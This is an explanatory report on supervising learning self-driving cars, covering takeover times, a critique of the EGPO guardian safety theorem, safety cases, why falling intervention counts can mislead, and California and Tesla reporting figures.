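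A request for help would probably not have saved the pedestrian either. The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, which is too late for most people to respond if they are doing something else. Until then, it had predicted her path incorrectly with high confidence.

The Volvo's own automatic emergency braking might have prevented the crash, but Uber's software switched it off whenever the software was driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement with the braking active, and the car avoided her in 17. In the other three, it hit her at less than 16 km/h.

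When Uber resumed testing nine months later, it put two people in each car again and left Volvo's braking system on. A new camera system sounded a chime and notified a supervisor when the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds. Uber also limited time in that seat to four hours per shift, with a break after two. The NTSB said these changes began to address the problem, but it did not measure how much more closely the new teams watched the road. A break after two hours also does little about a decline in attention that happens mostly in the first 15 minutes.

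### How long a handover takes

A robot-gated scheme relies on a person who may not be looking at the road when the car requests a takeover. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on such handovers and defines takeover time as the interval between the request and the driver's first deliberate input, usually a steering movement of more than 2 degrees or more than 10% pressure on the brake pedal.

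One of the reviewed studies compiled 520 cases from the literature and found a mean takeover time of 2.72 seconds. At 50 km/h, a car travels 38 metres in that time. The means of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The distributions have a long tail of slow responses, so a car that allows only the average time gives many drivers too little time. *Analysing the effect of gender on the human–machine interaction*, for example, reports a mean of 3.98 seconds but a slowest response of 16.3 seconds.

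A driver may not yet have the car under control after the first input. *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* measured 540 takeovers, in which drivers took an average of 3.12 seconds to react and press the takeover button, then another 3.89 seconds to regain control. That is about 7 seconds in total, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 97 metres. In the slowest case, regaining control alone took 21.2 seconds.

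Some cars give far less warning. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes tests on real vehicles in which two cars prompted the driver to take over only about half a second before they left their lane.

Requesting a takeover earlier helps only up to a point. Liang and colleagues found that drivers with very little time tend to overreact, which is itself dangerous. But if the request comes much too early, they may take it for a false alarm and ignore it.

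Liang and colleagues also calculated a mean response time of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four car manufacturers. Those drivers were probably test drivers who already had their eyes on the road. If so, the figures support the idea that trained supervisors respond quickly, but the data don't include errors to which nobody responded.

These delays support the claim that handovers are risky, but they don't show that fewer handovers would make driving safer. Suppose a car needs 100 handovers a month and one in 1,000 goes badly, so the expected number of bad handovers is 0.1 a month. If handovers fall to 10 a month but the supervisor gets so out of practice that one in 100 goes badly, the expected number is still 0.1.

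A handover is also riskier when the car requests it than when the person starts it, because a person responding to a request first has to work out what is happening. Replacing constant supervision with requests can therefore reduce the number of handovers but make each one more dangerous.

### Comparing a watcher with a gate

Experts also make mistakes when they control the car. In the human trial of EGPO, a training method that uses a guardian, the expert completed 95% of 20 simulated drives and averaged 0.3 collisions per drive. But an imperfect supervisor may still be worth keeping. A supervisor who misses 28% of the car's dangerous errors stops the other 72%, and removing her is safe only if something else stops at least as many.

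Three quantities decide whether a gate can replace her:

- w, the share of dangerous errors that a person who watches constantly fails to stop
- g, the share for which the gate sends no request, or sends it too late
- h, the share of timely requests to which the person on call fails to respond adequately

The gate is at least as safe as the watcher if

g + (1 − g) × h ≤ w

Suppose that w is 28%, as in the test-track experiment, and that people on call fail on 10% of requests. The gate can then miss at most 20% of dangerous errors, since 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28. If a well-trained pair of test drivers misses only 5%, no gate is good enough, because even if the gate caught every dangerous error, the people on call would still fail on 10% of them.

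The inequality leaves out the risk of needless handovers, and the 28% comes from a single kind of staged hazard. The inequality does show that the argument depends on a comparison, so we can conclude little about safety from evidence that people watch badly until someone measures how often the gate and the person on call fail.

Engineers can also use the gate to support a watcher instead of replacing her. If the gate misses 20% of errors and she independently misses 28%, together they miss 5.6%. This saves her no time, though, and she may come to rely on the gate's warnings and watch less carefully when there are none.

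### EGPO's guarantee

Peng and colleagues prove a limit on the danger during training with EGPO's guardian. Theorem 1 in their paper states that

V ≤ ε/(1 − γ) × (1 + 1/η + γK/(1 − γ))

The symbols have these meanings:

- V is the expected number of times that the car enters an unsafe state during a drive, with later times counting less.
- ε is the highest probability, in any situation, that the expert's own action leads straight to an unsafe state.
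- γ is the discount factor.
- η is the gate's threshold. The gate accepts an action only if the expert's probability for it is at least η.
- K is the size of the largest set of actions that the gate accepts in any one situation.

The proof in the appendix has three main steps. First, the expert chooses unsafe actions with total probability at most ε. Each action the gate accepts has probability at least η, so the unsafe actions among them cover an area of at most ε/η. Second, an expert who drives alone has an expected total of at most ε/(1 − γ). Third, the proof uses the performance difference lemma, which also underlies the formula for teaching value, to add the harm that the learner's accepted actions can cause immediately and later in the drive.

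Suppose that ε is 0.0001, γ is 0.99, η is 0.05 and K is 4. If steering and acceleration both range from −1 to 1, all possible actions form a square with an area of 4, so this value of K allows for a situation in which the gate accepts everything. Then

V ≤ 0.01 × (1 + 20 + 396) = 4.17

A limit of about 4.2 discounted failures per drive is too loose to certify safety. The same expert driving alone would have a limit of 0.01. Lowering the guardian's limit to 0.01 would require an ε of about 2.4 in ten million. At the pace of Peng and colleagues' experiments, where 200,000 steps take about 11 hours, that is one unsafe action in roughly 230 hours of driving.

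The paper's own expert averaged 1.26 collisions per test drive. A drive could last at most 1,500 steps, so the expert collided on average at least once every 1,200 steps or so. Even the 0.0001 in the example is therefore optimistic.

### Two problems in the proof

Most of the 4.17 comes from the term with K, which the proof doesn't need. At any step, the car can enter an unsafe state in only two ways. Either the gate accepts an unsafe action from the learner, which by the proof's own reasoning has a probability of at most ε/η, or the expert takes over and errs, which has a probability of at most ε. Adding these up over the drive gives

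V ≤ ε/(1 − γ) × (1 + 1/η)

With the same numbers, the limit is 0.21, about 20 times tighter. For the limit to reach 0.01, ε would have to be about 4.8 in a million.

The other, more serious problem is that the proof converts an area of unsafe actions into a probability that the learner chooses one of them. That works only if the learner's probability density (probability per unit of area) never exceeds 1. A learner that spreads its choices evenly over the whole square has a density of 0.25, but if it keeps its steering and acceleration each within a range of 0.1, its density is 100. In the example, the unsafe actions that pass the gate could cover an area of only 0.002, but the proof doesn't rule out a confident learner choosing one of them every time.

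If the density can reach 100, the tighter limit becomes 0.01 × (1 + 100/0.05), or about 20. The highest possible value of V is 100, so this limit guarantees very little.

The guardian works much better with a short list of separate actions than with continuous steering. Each unsafe action then has a probability of at most 0.0001 under the expert, far below the 0.05 threshold, so the gate blocks all of them. Only the expert's own errors remain, and the limit is 0.01.

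In practice, the guardian did far better than the theorem guarantees. With a trained policy as the expert, there were almost no collisions during training. In the trial with a human guardian, the total collision cost was 6.14 over 15,000 steps. Two methods without a guardian totaled 285 and 453 over nearly 200,000 steps each, or three to six times as much per step. These results come from a simulator, and the human trial used a single map, but they are better evidence for guardians than the theorem is.

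### A guardian who never looks away

Even a repaired theorem would cover only one way of limiting the expert's involvement, which is having the expert drive less. The theorem assumes that the guardian still compares every action with what the expert would do, without delay and before the car carries it out.

A human driver can't check each action before the car carries it out, as a program can. The EGPO experiments ran at five steps a second, so a driver who needs 2.72 seconds to take over would let through about 14 of the learner's actions before making any input. The theorem also requires the expert to be almost perfectly safe in every situation, including those the learner has already made dangerous. No driver can have a failure probability as low as 0.0001 when the car is half a second from a wall.

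The guarantee does not apply to robot-gated schemes such as Cai and colleagues' AIM, because the gate can only estimate what the expert would have done. The expert might have rejected an action that the gate accepts, so η no longer implies a limit on unsafe actions.

The theorem supports replacing a human guardian with a program that checks everything. But the program would have to err very rarely, and a program that drives that well might be worth using as the driver instead. Using it as a guardian makes most sense in a simulator, where it can read exact positions and speeds that would not be available to a real car.

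### Building a safety case

No theorem proves that reduced supervision is safe, so developers have to support it with evidence. They usually do this in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For a car that is still learning, they would have to show that whatever replaces the human supervisor stops at least as many dangerous errors as the supervisor did, on the roads where the car will drive.

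In simulated training, a missed takeover hurts nobody, so developers can reduce the expert's involvement as far as they like and need only consider how much worse the learner drives as a result. They can also let the learner crash thousands of times to find out which errors the gate misses, although a simulator contains only the hazards that someone has programmed.

Testing on a closed track puts staff at risk but not the public, and the car still has real brakes, sensors and delays between request and response. Uber trained its operators on a closed track with motorised dummies that acted as pedestrians. Developers could use the same kind of dummies to test a gate while the person on call is busy with other work.

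On a public road, other people bear part of the risk, so the supervisor should stay until testing has shown how often the gate fails. Every takeover by an attentive supervisor tests the gate, because the software can record whether the gate would have requested help and how many seconds before the takeover. A request should count as timely only if it gives even slow responders enough time to take over.

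The supervisor also misses some errors, which complicates the calculation. Suppose that, over many drives, she stops 80 dangerous errors and the gate makes timely requests for 90, including 72 of her 80. The gate therefore caught 90% of the errors she stopped. If the two miss errors independently, the gate also caught about 90% of all dangerous errors, so there were about 100 in total. Together they caught 98, so about two were missed by both. If they tend to miss the same errors, such as those involving a pedestrian who crosses where nobody expects one, the number missed by both is higher.

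Confirming a low miss rate takes a lot of data. A gate would have to catch about 300 dangerous errors in a row to show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1% of them. A car that makes one such error every 1,000 km would need to drive about 300,000 km under supervision to produce that many, and developers might have to repeat the test after a major software update.

Developers can reduce the risk in other ways while they collect this evidence. Before the fatal crash in Tempe, Uber tested at up to 72 km/h. Afterwards, it tested only on a loop of about 1.6 km near its Pittsburgh offices, at no more than 40 km/h. With the same braking force, a car stops from 40 km/h in less than a third of the distance it needs from 72 km/h. A safety case for the loop would not apply to a faster road, so each extension of the testing needs new evidence.

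A fallback controller, a simpler system that brakes or stops the car when the main one fails, can protect people during the seconds before a human responds. It should have its own sensors where possible, so that it doesn't repeat the main system's mistakes. A fallback controller can also brake unnecessarily and cause a rear-end collision. Uber had suppressed emergency braking partly to avoid such false alarms. After removing the suppression, it reported no increase in false alarms at speeds of up to 40 km/h, but this result may not hold on faster roads.

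### Standards for testing with and without a driver

For tests with a person on board, the main guidance is SAE J3018, SAE International's *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing of Prototype Automated Driving System (ADS)-Operated Vehicles* (2020). It covers how test drivers are trained and how they oversee prototypes on public roads. The 2015 edition already included advice on graduated road testing. The 2020 edition drew on *Best Practice for in-vehicle fallback test driver (safety operator) selection* (2019) from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry group. That document sets out how companies should choose drivers, train them, introduce them to public roads and periodically re-evaluate them. Re-evaluation matters because an operator's habits can change after training, as they apparently did in Tempe.

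A different standard, UL 4600 (UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products*, 2023), applies to vehicles that drive without human supervision and without any expectation that a person will step in. The third edition also covers self-driving lorries. According to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023), a safety case must make a convincing and valid claim, supported by evidence, that the product is safe for a particular use in a specified environment. The standard lists topics that developers have to consider, but UL describes its requirements as necessary and possibly not sufficient, so a developer can't prove that a car is safe just by working through the list.

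*Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) explains that older standards aren't enough because they cover faults in hardware and software, and functions that fall short of what a task requires, but not the probabilistic behavior of a learned driving system. The paper therefore combines UL 4600 with ISO 5083, both standards for automated driving safety.

Legal conditions for removing the driver can be much weaker. An order that Arizona's governor issued in March 2018 required a company testing cars with nobody inside to state in writing that the cars met federal safety standards or had an exemption, could stop themselves safely after a failure, and satisfied the rules on registration, licensing and insurance. The statement was due within 60 days of the start of testing, and the state's transportation department had no process for checking it. The NTSB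 recommended that Arizona require an application before any automated test, with or without a driver, and have experts review it, including a plan for managing inattentive operators.

A robot-gated car on a public road fits neither standard well. J3018 is written for test drivers in the vehicle and excludes remote ones, while UL 4600 is written for cars that don't depend on human intervention to drive safely. If a car drives unwatched but needs a person to answer within seconds, its developer has to separately justify the most uncertain parts of the arrangement, which are how often the gate fails to request help and how often the person responds too late. Alternatively, the developer can design the car to stop safely when nobody answers, so that a late response causes a delay instead of a crash.

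## Whether fewer interventions show competence

A safety case needs evidence of how well the car drives, and the number of interventions is the easiest evidence to collect. If that number falls from one version of the software to the next, developers may infer that the learner has improved. Testing that inference requires a definition of competence that doesn't depend on interventions, so competence here means how well the learner performs without assistance over a stated range of conditions.

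A success rate depends heavily on the range of conditions tested. *Mulligan* (Ankile, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested a simulated robot arm that fits a square nut over a peg. The arm made 50 attempts from each of 80 starting positions and succeeded in 86% of them. The hardest quarter of the positions accounted for 95% of the failures, so the arm succeeded about 47% of the time from those positions and 99% of the time from the rest. A car's success rate can differ as much between an empty motorway and a busy junction.

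### What makes up the count

Over a given distance,

interventions = H × e × c + n

H is the number of hard situations the car meets, e the chance that the learner errs in one of them, c the share of errors the supervisor catches, and n the number of needless takeovers. Only e describes the learner's competence. The supervisor misses H × e × (1 − c) errors.

Suppose that an old and a new version of the software drive equal distances, with no needless takeovers:

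| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 100 | 80 |
| Share caught | 90% | 45% |
| Interventions | 90 | 36 |
| Uncaught errors | 10 | 44 |

Interventions fell by 60%, but errors fell by only 20%. The rest of the drop came from worse supervision, which halved the share of errors that were caught. The number of uncaught errors more than quadrupled. These errors may not attract attention because many do no visible harm, as when a car runs a red light and nobody is crossing.

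The drop in the share caught is exaggerated for illustration, but its direction is plausible. *Classification of Safety Driver Attention During Autonomous Vehicle Operation*, a 2023 paper on monitoring test drivers, likewise calculates observed failures as the system's failure rate times the share the supervisor fails to prevent. It also warns that supervisors find it harder to ensure safety as the system matures. If so, c tends to fall along with e, and both declines reduce the count.

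Needless takeovers can distort the comparison further. If the old version's supervisor had taken over another 60 times without need, the count would have fallen by 76%, from 150 to 36, even if both versions drove the same as before. The count can also fall simply because the car has learned its driver's preferred speed, as in *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*.

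### Lower counts without better driving

The simplest way to reduce interventions is to choose an easier route. Suppose a learner makes 2 errors per 1,000 km on motorways and 50 in cities, and its supervisor intervenes every time. If it drives half its distance in cities, she intervenes 26 times per 1,000 km. If it drives only a tenth of its distance there, she intervenes 6.8 times, a drop of 74% without any learning. Conversely, when Hu and colleagues moved their simulated car to a new route, takeovers immediately rose.

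A better learner can need more help if it faces harder situations. Ankile and colleagues taught a real robot arm to fit a rope into two clips. In one set of training runs they chose the starting positions at random, and in the other they often returned to positions where the arm had failed. In the last round, people controlled the arm 35.1% of the time with random positions and 39.3% of the time with the harder ones. But Ankile and colleagues also tested the policies from the previous round without help, starting both from the same 50 positions. The policy trained from random positions succeeded 4 times, and the one trained from harder positions succeeded at least 15 times. Reporting interventions per type of situation, such as per 100 unprotected left turns, would expose a change in the route.

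A tired or trusting supervisor intervenes less often because they miss errors. *From Awareness to Intent* (2026) cites an experiment by Louw and colleagues in which lane-keeping systems failed without warning. Drivers who were busy with something else responded more slowly and left their lane more often. Planting faults and counting how many the supervisor catches would reveal whether they are missing more errors.

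Even the design of the steering can change the number of takeovers. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026), 24 people supervised the same simple automated steering in a simulator. The driver and car turned the wheel together in one mode, while in the other the car gave up control when the driver pushed hard enough. The researchers recorded more takeovers in the first mode, although they had to define a takeover differently in each.

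A car that barely moves gives its supervisor little to correct, as happened with HACO's parked car. Developers can detect this by reporting arrivals and speed alongside interventions. In Hu and colleagues' tests on dangerous traffic scenes, the car trained with SAGE averaged 7.94 metres per second and the one trained with SAC averaged 8.38. This 5% difference in speed is unlikely to explain why SAGE's car had less than a third as many collisions as SAC's.

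In a robot-gated scheme, the number of interventions can fall because the gate triggers fewer requests for help. Engineers can quickly cause this by raising the threshold for a request. An expert review of a random sample of steps without requests would reveal the problem. Cai and colleagues used a program as the expert, so they could check every step. They found that gates with fixed uncertainty thresholds triggered too few requests in situations that called for sharp turns or hard braking.

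Some failures are too sudden for anyone to catch. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* (Paula, Bauder and colleagues, 2023) describes tests of 32 people in a simulator built around a real car body. In one scenario, the automated car drifted into the oncoming lane in a bend, and none of the drivers kept it in its own lane. They took 1.18 to 1.74 seconds to steer, partly because they first had to put their hands back on the wheel. In the other, the car braked hard for no reason, and 25 of the 32 failed to override it with the accelerator.

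A takeover log would be misleading in both scenarios. The drivers in the bend took over, so a count would not distinguish their late corrections from successful ones. If the needless braking ends before the driver overrides it, the log may contain no takeover. Recording lane departures, hard braking and near-collisions regardless of who had control would fix this.

### Intervention rates and test success

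In their experiments with AIM, Cai and colleagues report both the intervention rate in training and the success rate in unassisted tests, so the two can be compared directly. They used MetaDrive for driving and MiniGrid, a simple simulated world where an agent must find its way through rooms and doors.

| Method | Driving: intervention rate | Driving: test success | MiniGrid: intervention rate | MiniGrid: test success |
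|---|---|---|---|---|
| PVP | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.12 | 0.34 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| AIM | 0.24 | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.63 |
| HG-DAgger | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| EnsembleDAgger | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.38 |

PVP had the lowest intervention rate, but AIM's learner succeeded far more often. The other four methods had intervention rates from 0.19 to 0.55, yet their success rates were all between 0.58 and 0.62, a smaller spread than there typically was between repeated runs of the same method.

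In MiniGrid, AIM had both the lowest rate and the best agent. Among the other methods, though, the two with the lowest rates had the worst agents. HG-DAgger and PVP had the same rate, but PVP's agent succeeded in 34% of tests and HG-DAgger's in 20%.

These rates are averages over whole training runs, so they include the learners' early mistakes. The runs also differed in length. In the driving test, ThriftyDAgger and EnsembleDAgger had the same budget of expert steps, so the difference in their rates reflects how quickly each gate used up that budget. The table is therefore good evidence against ranking different methods by their intervention rates, but much weaker evidence about a single learner whose rate falls over time.

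### When a falling count is informative

The count can be useful for judging a single learner. If the supervisor, the mix of routes and the threshold for intervening stay the same, H, c and n should stay roughly constant, and a lasting fall in interventions most likely means the learner makes fewer errors. The count is easy to collect because the computer already logs every takeover. It is also available early, when the car is still too dangerous to test on a road without a supervisor.

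The number of human takeovers can fall as a system gets better at working without help. As the household robots trained by Ai and colleagues needed fewer takeovers, their average success rate without help rose from 25.6% to 93.9%.

The number of takeovers was still a poor measure of how much Ai and colleagues' robots improved. The robots' failure rate fell by 92%, from 74.4% to 6.1%, while takeovers fell by 63%. Part of the gap arises because the robots had one more round of training between the last takeover count and the final tests. Operators may also have stepped in during attempts that would have succeeded anyway.

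Ankile and colleagues' results also support using the count to track one learner's progress, but not to compare two learners. With both of their main methods, the share of time under human control generally fell from round to round, and the shares were similar for the two methods. But in the final unassisted tests, one method's success rate was 10 to 34 percentage points higher than the other's, depending on the task.

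Keeping the supervisor constant is difficult because the same person may come to trust the car over months of supervising it. Developers can reduce this problem by alternating the old and new versions within the same week, with the same people and routes, instead of comparing the new version with last year's intervention count.

### Unassisted tests on new scenes

An unassisted test should use new scenes, because familiar ones can make a learner look much safer than it is. In ordinary traffic, the car trained with SAGE collided in 4.8% of the scenes used for training and in 8.8% of new ones.

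Success with a supervisor present is even less informative about the policy's competence. Across Ankile and colleagues' three real tasks, the robot and its operator together completed 98% of 1,009 attempts. In the last round of the rope task with random starting positions, they completed all 100 attempts, although the policy alone had completed only 4 of 50.

Ankile and colleagues tested their policies separately from training. Each test used 50 starting positions, spread evenly over the whole range, that no policy had trained from. Counting interventions during training would have given a biased estimate, because the team deliberately included many hard positions in training and operators often stepped in before knowing whether the arm would fail.

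For two of the tasks, the researchers drew new starting positions each round to avoid gradually tuning the system to one test, so they could not directly compare success rates from different rounds. For the rope task, they waited until the end and tested all 15 policies from the same starting positions. Car developers could similarly keep a set of scenes out of training and test every version of the driving software on it. A test on a public road would need a safety driver, so fully unassisted tests of an unfinished car belong in a simulator or on a closed track.

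### Replaying takeovers

Replaying a drive in simulation can show whether a takeover was necessary. *VP-AutoTest*, a 2025 paper on a testing platform, describes a car turning left at a T-junction as another vehicle approached from the opposite direction. The safety operator took over, slowed down and let the other vehicle pass. The platform then simulated the rest of the drive from the moment of the takeover, with the car's own software in control. In the simulation, the car turned first, with gentler braking, and the other vehicle slowed down to let it through.

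The paper treats the takeover as inappropriate, but whether it was depends on how the simulated driver behaved. A car turning left usually has to give way to oncoming traffic, and a real driver might not have slowed down, so the operator may well have been right to take over.

A road test can't show what would have happened if the car had acted differently, because each real drive has only one outcome. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) therefore uses the CARLA simulator to run the same scene several times with different actions by the car. Everything else in the scene can repeat exactly, so differences in outcome come from the car's actions, but the other road users don't react to the car.

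Software can also sort takeovers by cause. *DRARL* (2025) presents a method that looks for the reason behind each disengagement, so that training can skip those that have no apparent reason or had nothing to do with the driving policy. The paper tests how well the method recognises takeovers without a reason by giving it 2,400 moments of normal driving and treating each as if a driver had taken over.

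Both techniques help estimate n, the number of needless takeovers, but they start from the takeovers in the log, so they can't find errors that the supervisor missed. In the example with two software versions, replaying all 36 of the new version's interventions would not find any of its 44 uncaught errors.

### Planting faults

Researchers can estimate how many errors a supervisor misses by causing some deliberately. In George and colleagues' simulator, each participant supervised eight automated drives of about 100 seconds on a two-lane road. In every drive, the car overtook slower traffic and at some point steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, as if it had failed to detect the rider. The researchers varied the rider's position so that participants could not learn when to expect the fault. They measured the time from the start of the faulty manoeuvre to the participant's first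 response, and how close the car came to a collision.

The same design could measure a supervisor's catch rate, but would probably overestimate it. George and colleagues had warned the participants that the system might cause collisions, and a fault occurred in every drive. A supervisor who sees one fault in a month is likely to be less alert. Planted faults should therefore resemble the learner's real errors and be rare, though their rarity makes the test slow.

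With a measured catch rate, developers can correct the count:

estimated errors = (interventions − needless takeovers) / share caught

For the new version in the example, this gives 36 / 0.45 = 80 errors. The accuracy of this estimate depends on the accuracy of the catch rate. If the supervisor catches 9 of 20 planted faults, the true catch rate could plausibly be from 26% to 66%, which puts the number of errors between about 55 and 140. Since the old version made 100, this wouldn't show whether the learner had improved. If the supervisor catches 90 of 200, the range narrows to about 69 to 94 errors, without accounting for chance variation in the 36 interventions.

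These tests also belong in a simulator or on a closed track, but a supervisor who knows she is in a test may watch more carefully there than on an ordinary shift.

### Blind comparisons

A supervisor who knows she is watching the new version may trust it more and intervene less. In a blind comparison, she doesn't know which version is in control. *The Gaussian Is Enough* (2026), a study of robot arms, does this by running all the versions in random order from each starting position before moving on to the next. This prevents the operator's expectations from favouring one version and spreads gradual changes, such as wear or fading attention, about equally across all of them.

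Changes in a laboratory can greatly affect a robot's success rate. Ankile and colleagues cite a report by Kress-Gazit and colleagues in which a robot policy succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts. After an unrelated change to the laboratory, the same policy failed in all 8 attempts from identical starting conditions. If the researchers had tested a new policy only after the change, they might have blamed that policy for the failures.

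Traffic on real roads differs from drive to drive, so developers can't match starting conditions as they can for a robot arm. *RoboArena* (2025) offers an approach that may suit cars better. Evaluators at different institutions choose their own tasks and scenes, and compare two policies at a time without knowing which is which. The organisers then combine many of these comparisons into a ranking.

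A company could do something similar by randomly assigning software versions to its test cars each morning and not telling the supervisors which car has which version. Supervisors might still recognise a version by the way it brakes, so the company could check whether the blinding had worked by asking them to guess the version at the end of each shift.

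## Intervention counts on public roads

Blind comparisons require a company's cooperation, so outsiders mostly rely on the figures companies have to publish. For years, the best-known figures came from California, where companies testing self-driving cars had to report disengagements to the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). The state ended that requirement in April 2026.

### California's disengagement reports

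The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) gives the old definition of a disengagement, which occurred when the autonomous mode was switched off because the technology had failed or the test driver had to take control immediately for safety. Companies reported each year how many miles their test cars had driven, and where, how and why disengagements had happened.

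Companies had to judge for themselves when safety required a takeover. Even the California DMV and the Assembly describe the old rule differently. The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, which explains the new rules, describes the old one as covering any deactivation, including precautionary and routine takeovers. Suppose two companies each drive 100,000 miles with 100 takeovers, 10 of them urgent. If one reports them all and the other only the urgent ones, the first gets 1,000 miles per disengagement and the second 10,000, although their cars drive equally well.

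Routes also differed. The reports left out simulation, private roads and testing in other states, according to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026). A company could practise difficult manoeuvres elsewhere and drive familiar streets in California. The reports also left out cars operating under a deployment permit, which allows commercial service. Companies drove about 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025, but Waymo alone drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and September 2025, according to the State Assembly.

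Crowe (2021), in *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing*, ranked Waymo first with 29,945 miles per disengagement and Cruise second with 28,520, a difference of 5%. In October 2023, a hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which stopped and then dragged the pedestrian about six metres. The California DMV revoked Cruise's permit after claims that the company had misrepresented the crash. Nothing in the 2021 ranking suggested that the two companies would fare so differently, although both had nearly three more years of development before the crash.

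A public ranking also gives companies a reason to discourage early takeovers, which are often the safest kind. The DMV says it did not design the reports for comparing companies. Developers told the DMV that disengagements were less closely linked to safety than the alternatives, because test drivers often take over for routine reasons. The developers had an interest in reporting less, but their objection is sound, and the DMV accepted it.

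### What California requires now

The new rules took effect on 28 April 2026. California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) sets out which reports each kind of permit requires:

| Report | Testing with a driver | Driverless testing | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | yes | yes | yes |
| Miles travelled | monthly | monthly | quarterly |
| Takeovers after a system failure | monthly | no | quarterly, if the car relies on a human to take over |
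| Immobilisations | no | monthly | quarterly |
| Hard braking | monthly | monthly | no |

Companies had to report collisions under the new rules immediately. Monthly reports began on 26 August, and the first quarterly reports were due by 30 September. Since July, police officers have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance when a self-driving car appears to break a traffic law, and the company must send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours.

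An immobilisation occurs when a driverless car stops in a live traffic lane and can't continue by itself, so someone has to retrieve it or drive it away, in person or remotely. A braking event counts if the car slows by at least 3 metres per second and brakes harder than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second. The car must be in autonomous mode on a road with a speed limit of at least 35 mph (56 km/h). The DMV set these thresholds to avoid counting sensible braking.

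The rules now cover commercial services. Immobilisations and hard braking also depend less on a test driver's judgement than disengagements did. But the new takeover report is much narrower than the old one. Under the California DMV's adopted text, a takeover counts only if the driver was responding to a system failure, meaning a malfunction or degradation that prevents the system from driving reliably. Companies must report these failures regardless of what a simulation predicts would have happened next.

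A learned driving system can make a dangerous mistake while all its parts work as designed. For example, the network might misjudge a cyclist's path, and the test driver steers away. A company could argue that nothing malfunctioned, so whether such takeovers are reported depends largely on how broadly the DMV interprets "degradation". The braking report wouldn't include the incident either if the driver switched off the autonomous mode before braking.

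### Miles between interventions in Teslas

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, brakes and changes lanes, but the driver must watch the road throughout. California's disengagement reports did not cover such driver assistance, so owners have kept their own count. The FSD Community Tracker classes a disengagement as critical if the driver took over to avoid an accident, a red-light violation or another unsafe action. It is non-critical if the car was only in the wrong lane or driving discourteously. A light tap on the accelerator counts as an intervention but not a disengagement.

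Fortune (2025) reported in July that the tracker showed about one critical disengagement every 340 miles for the latest version of FSD, across city and motorway driving. At that rate, someone who drove 10,000 miles a year with FSD would have about 29 critical disengagements. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had cited the tracker as proof of progress while refusing to share the company's own data.

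The contributing drivers are volunteers who decide for themselves whether a takeover was critical, and the tracker gives its top contributors weekly recognition. These volunteers may drive on different roads from other owners or take over more readily. The tracker can still show a large change if the same people keep reporting in the same way, but its headline figure mixes road types and software versions.

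In January 2025, Fortune (2025) examined Musk's claim that FSD was improving exponentially. In city driving, the distance between critical interventions had risen from 21 miles to 40. The motorway figures exaggerated the recent improvement, because the older version's average included data from before Tesla switched motorway driving to a neural network. Measured only from that switch, the improvement looked much closer to linear.

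A later jump is even harder to interpret. In *The Tracker Shows a Collapse*, Roth reports that the distance between critical disengagements appeared to rise 20-fold with version 14.1, fall almost to version 13's level with 14.2, and stay low through 14.3. A car might improve that much and then get worse, but a change in who was reporting could produce the same pattern.

In May 2026, Tesla Oracle's *Tesla FSD v14.3.3 (2026.14.6.6) adds a new FSD intervention-free live streak counter* reported that Tesla's screen now shows owners the miles driven since their last intervention. This could make the data worse, since a driver with a long streak has a small reason to wait and see whether the car recovers before taking over.

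According to *Tesla FSD Crosses 14 Billion Miles*, a post by the Tesla accessory seller Basenor, Tesla said in August 2026 that FSD could drive more than 25,000 miles between driver interventions. That is over 70 times the tracker's figure from the year before. At that rate, someone driving 10,000 miles a year would intervene about once every two and a half years, so Tesla probably doesn't count most everyday takeovers. Without Tesla's definition of an intervention, the two figures can't be compared.

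### Tesla's collision figures

Tesla publishes much more about collisions than about interventions. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* gives the company's figure for the United States and Canada as 830 major collisions in about 4.4 billion miles with FSD engaged, or one every 5.3 million miles. With that many collisions, chance alone would shift the rate by only about 7% either way.

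Tesla acknowledges that its records differ from the government's and that many ordinary crashes are never reported to the police, but it argues that the improvement is large enough to outweigh the limits of its method. Safety researcher Phil Koopman disagrees. His *New Tesla FSD safety data* calls the company's November 2025 report "marketing puffery" and finds that none of its headline claims survive scrutiny. One problem is that the average American car in the comparison is more than 12 years old. Newer cars have better brakes and automatic emergency braking, so part of the difference may not come from FSD.

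Road type also matters. InsideEVs reported Tesla's early 2025 figures for its older Autopilot system as one crash every 7.44 million miles with Autopilot and one every 1.51 million without it. The site asked how many of the Autopilot miles were on motorways. If most were, the difference is partly due to motorways having fewer crashes per mile.

Even a perfect comparison would measure the car and its driver together, so a car could have a good collision record under supervision and still be unable to drive safely alone. Suppose that one in 1,000 critical disengagements would have ended in a major collision if nobody had taken over. At the tracker's rate of one critical disengagement every 340 miles, the car without a driver would have a major collision every 340,000 miles, about 16 times as often as Tesla's figure of one every 5.3 million miles. This calculation is only an illustration, because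 the two figures come from different drivers and software versions.

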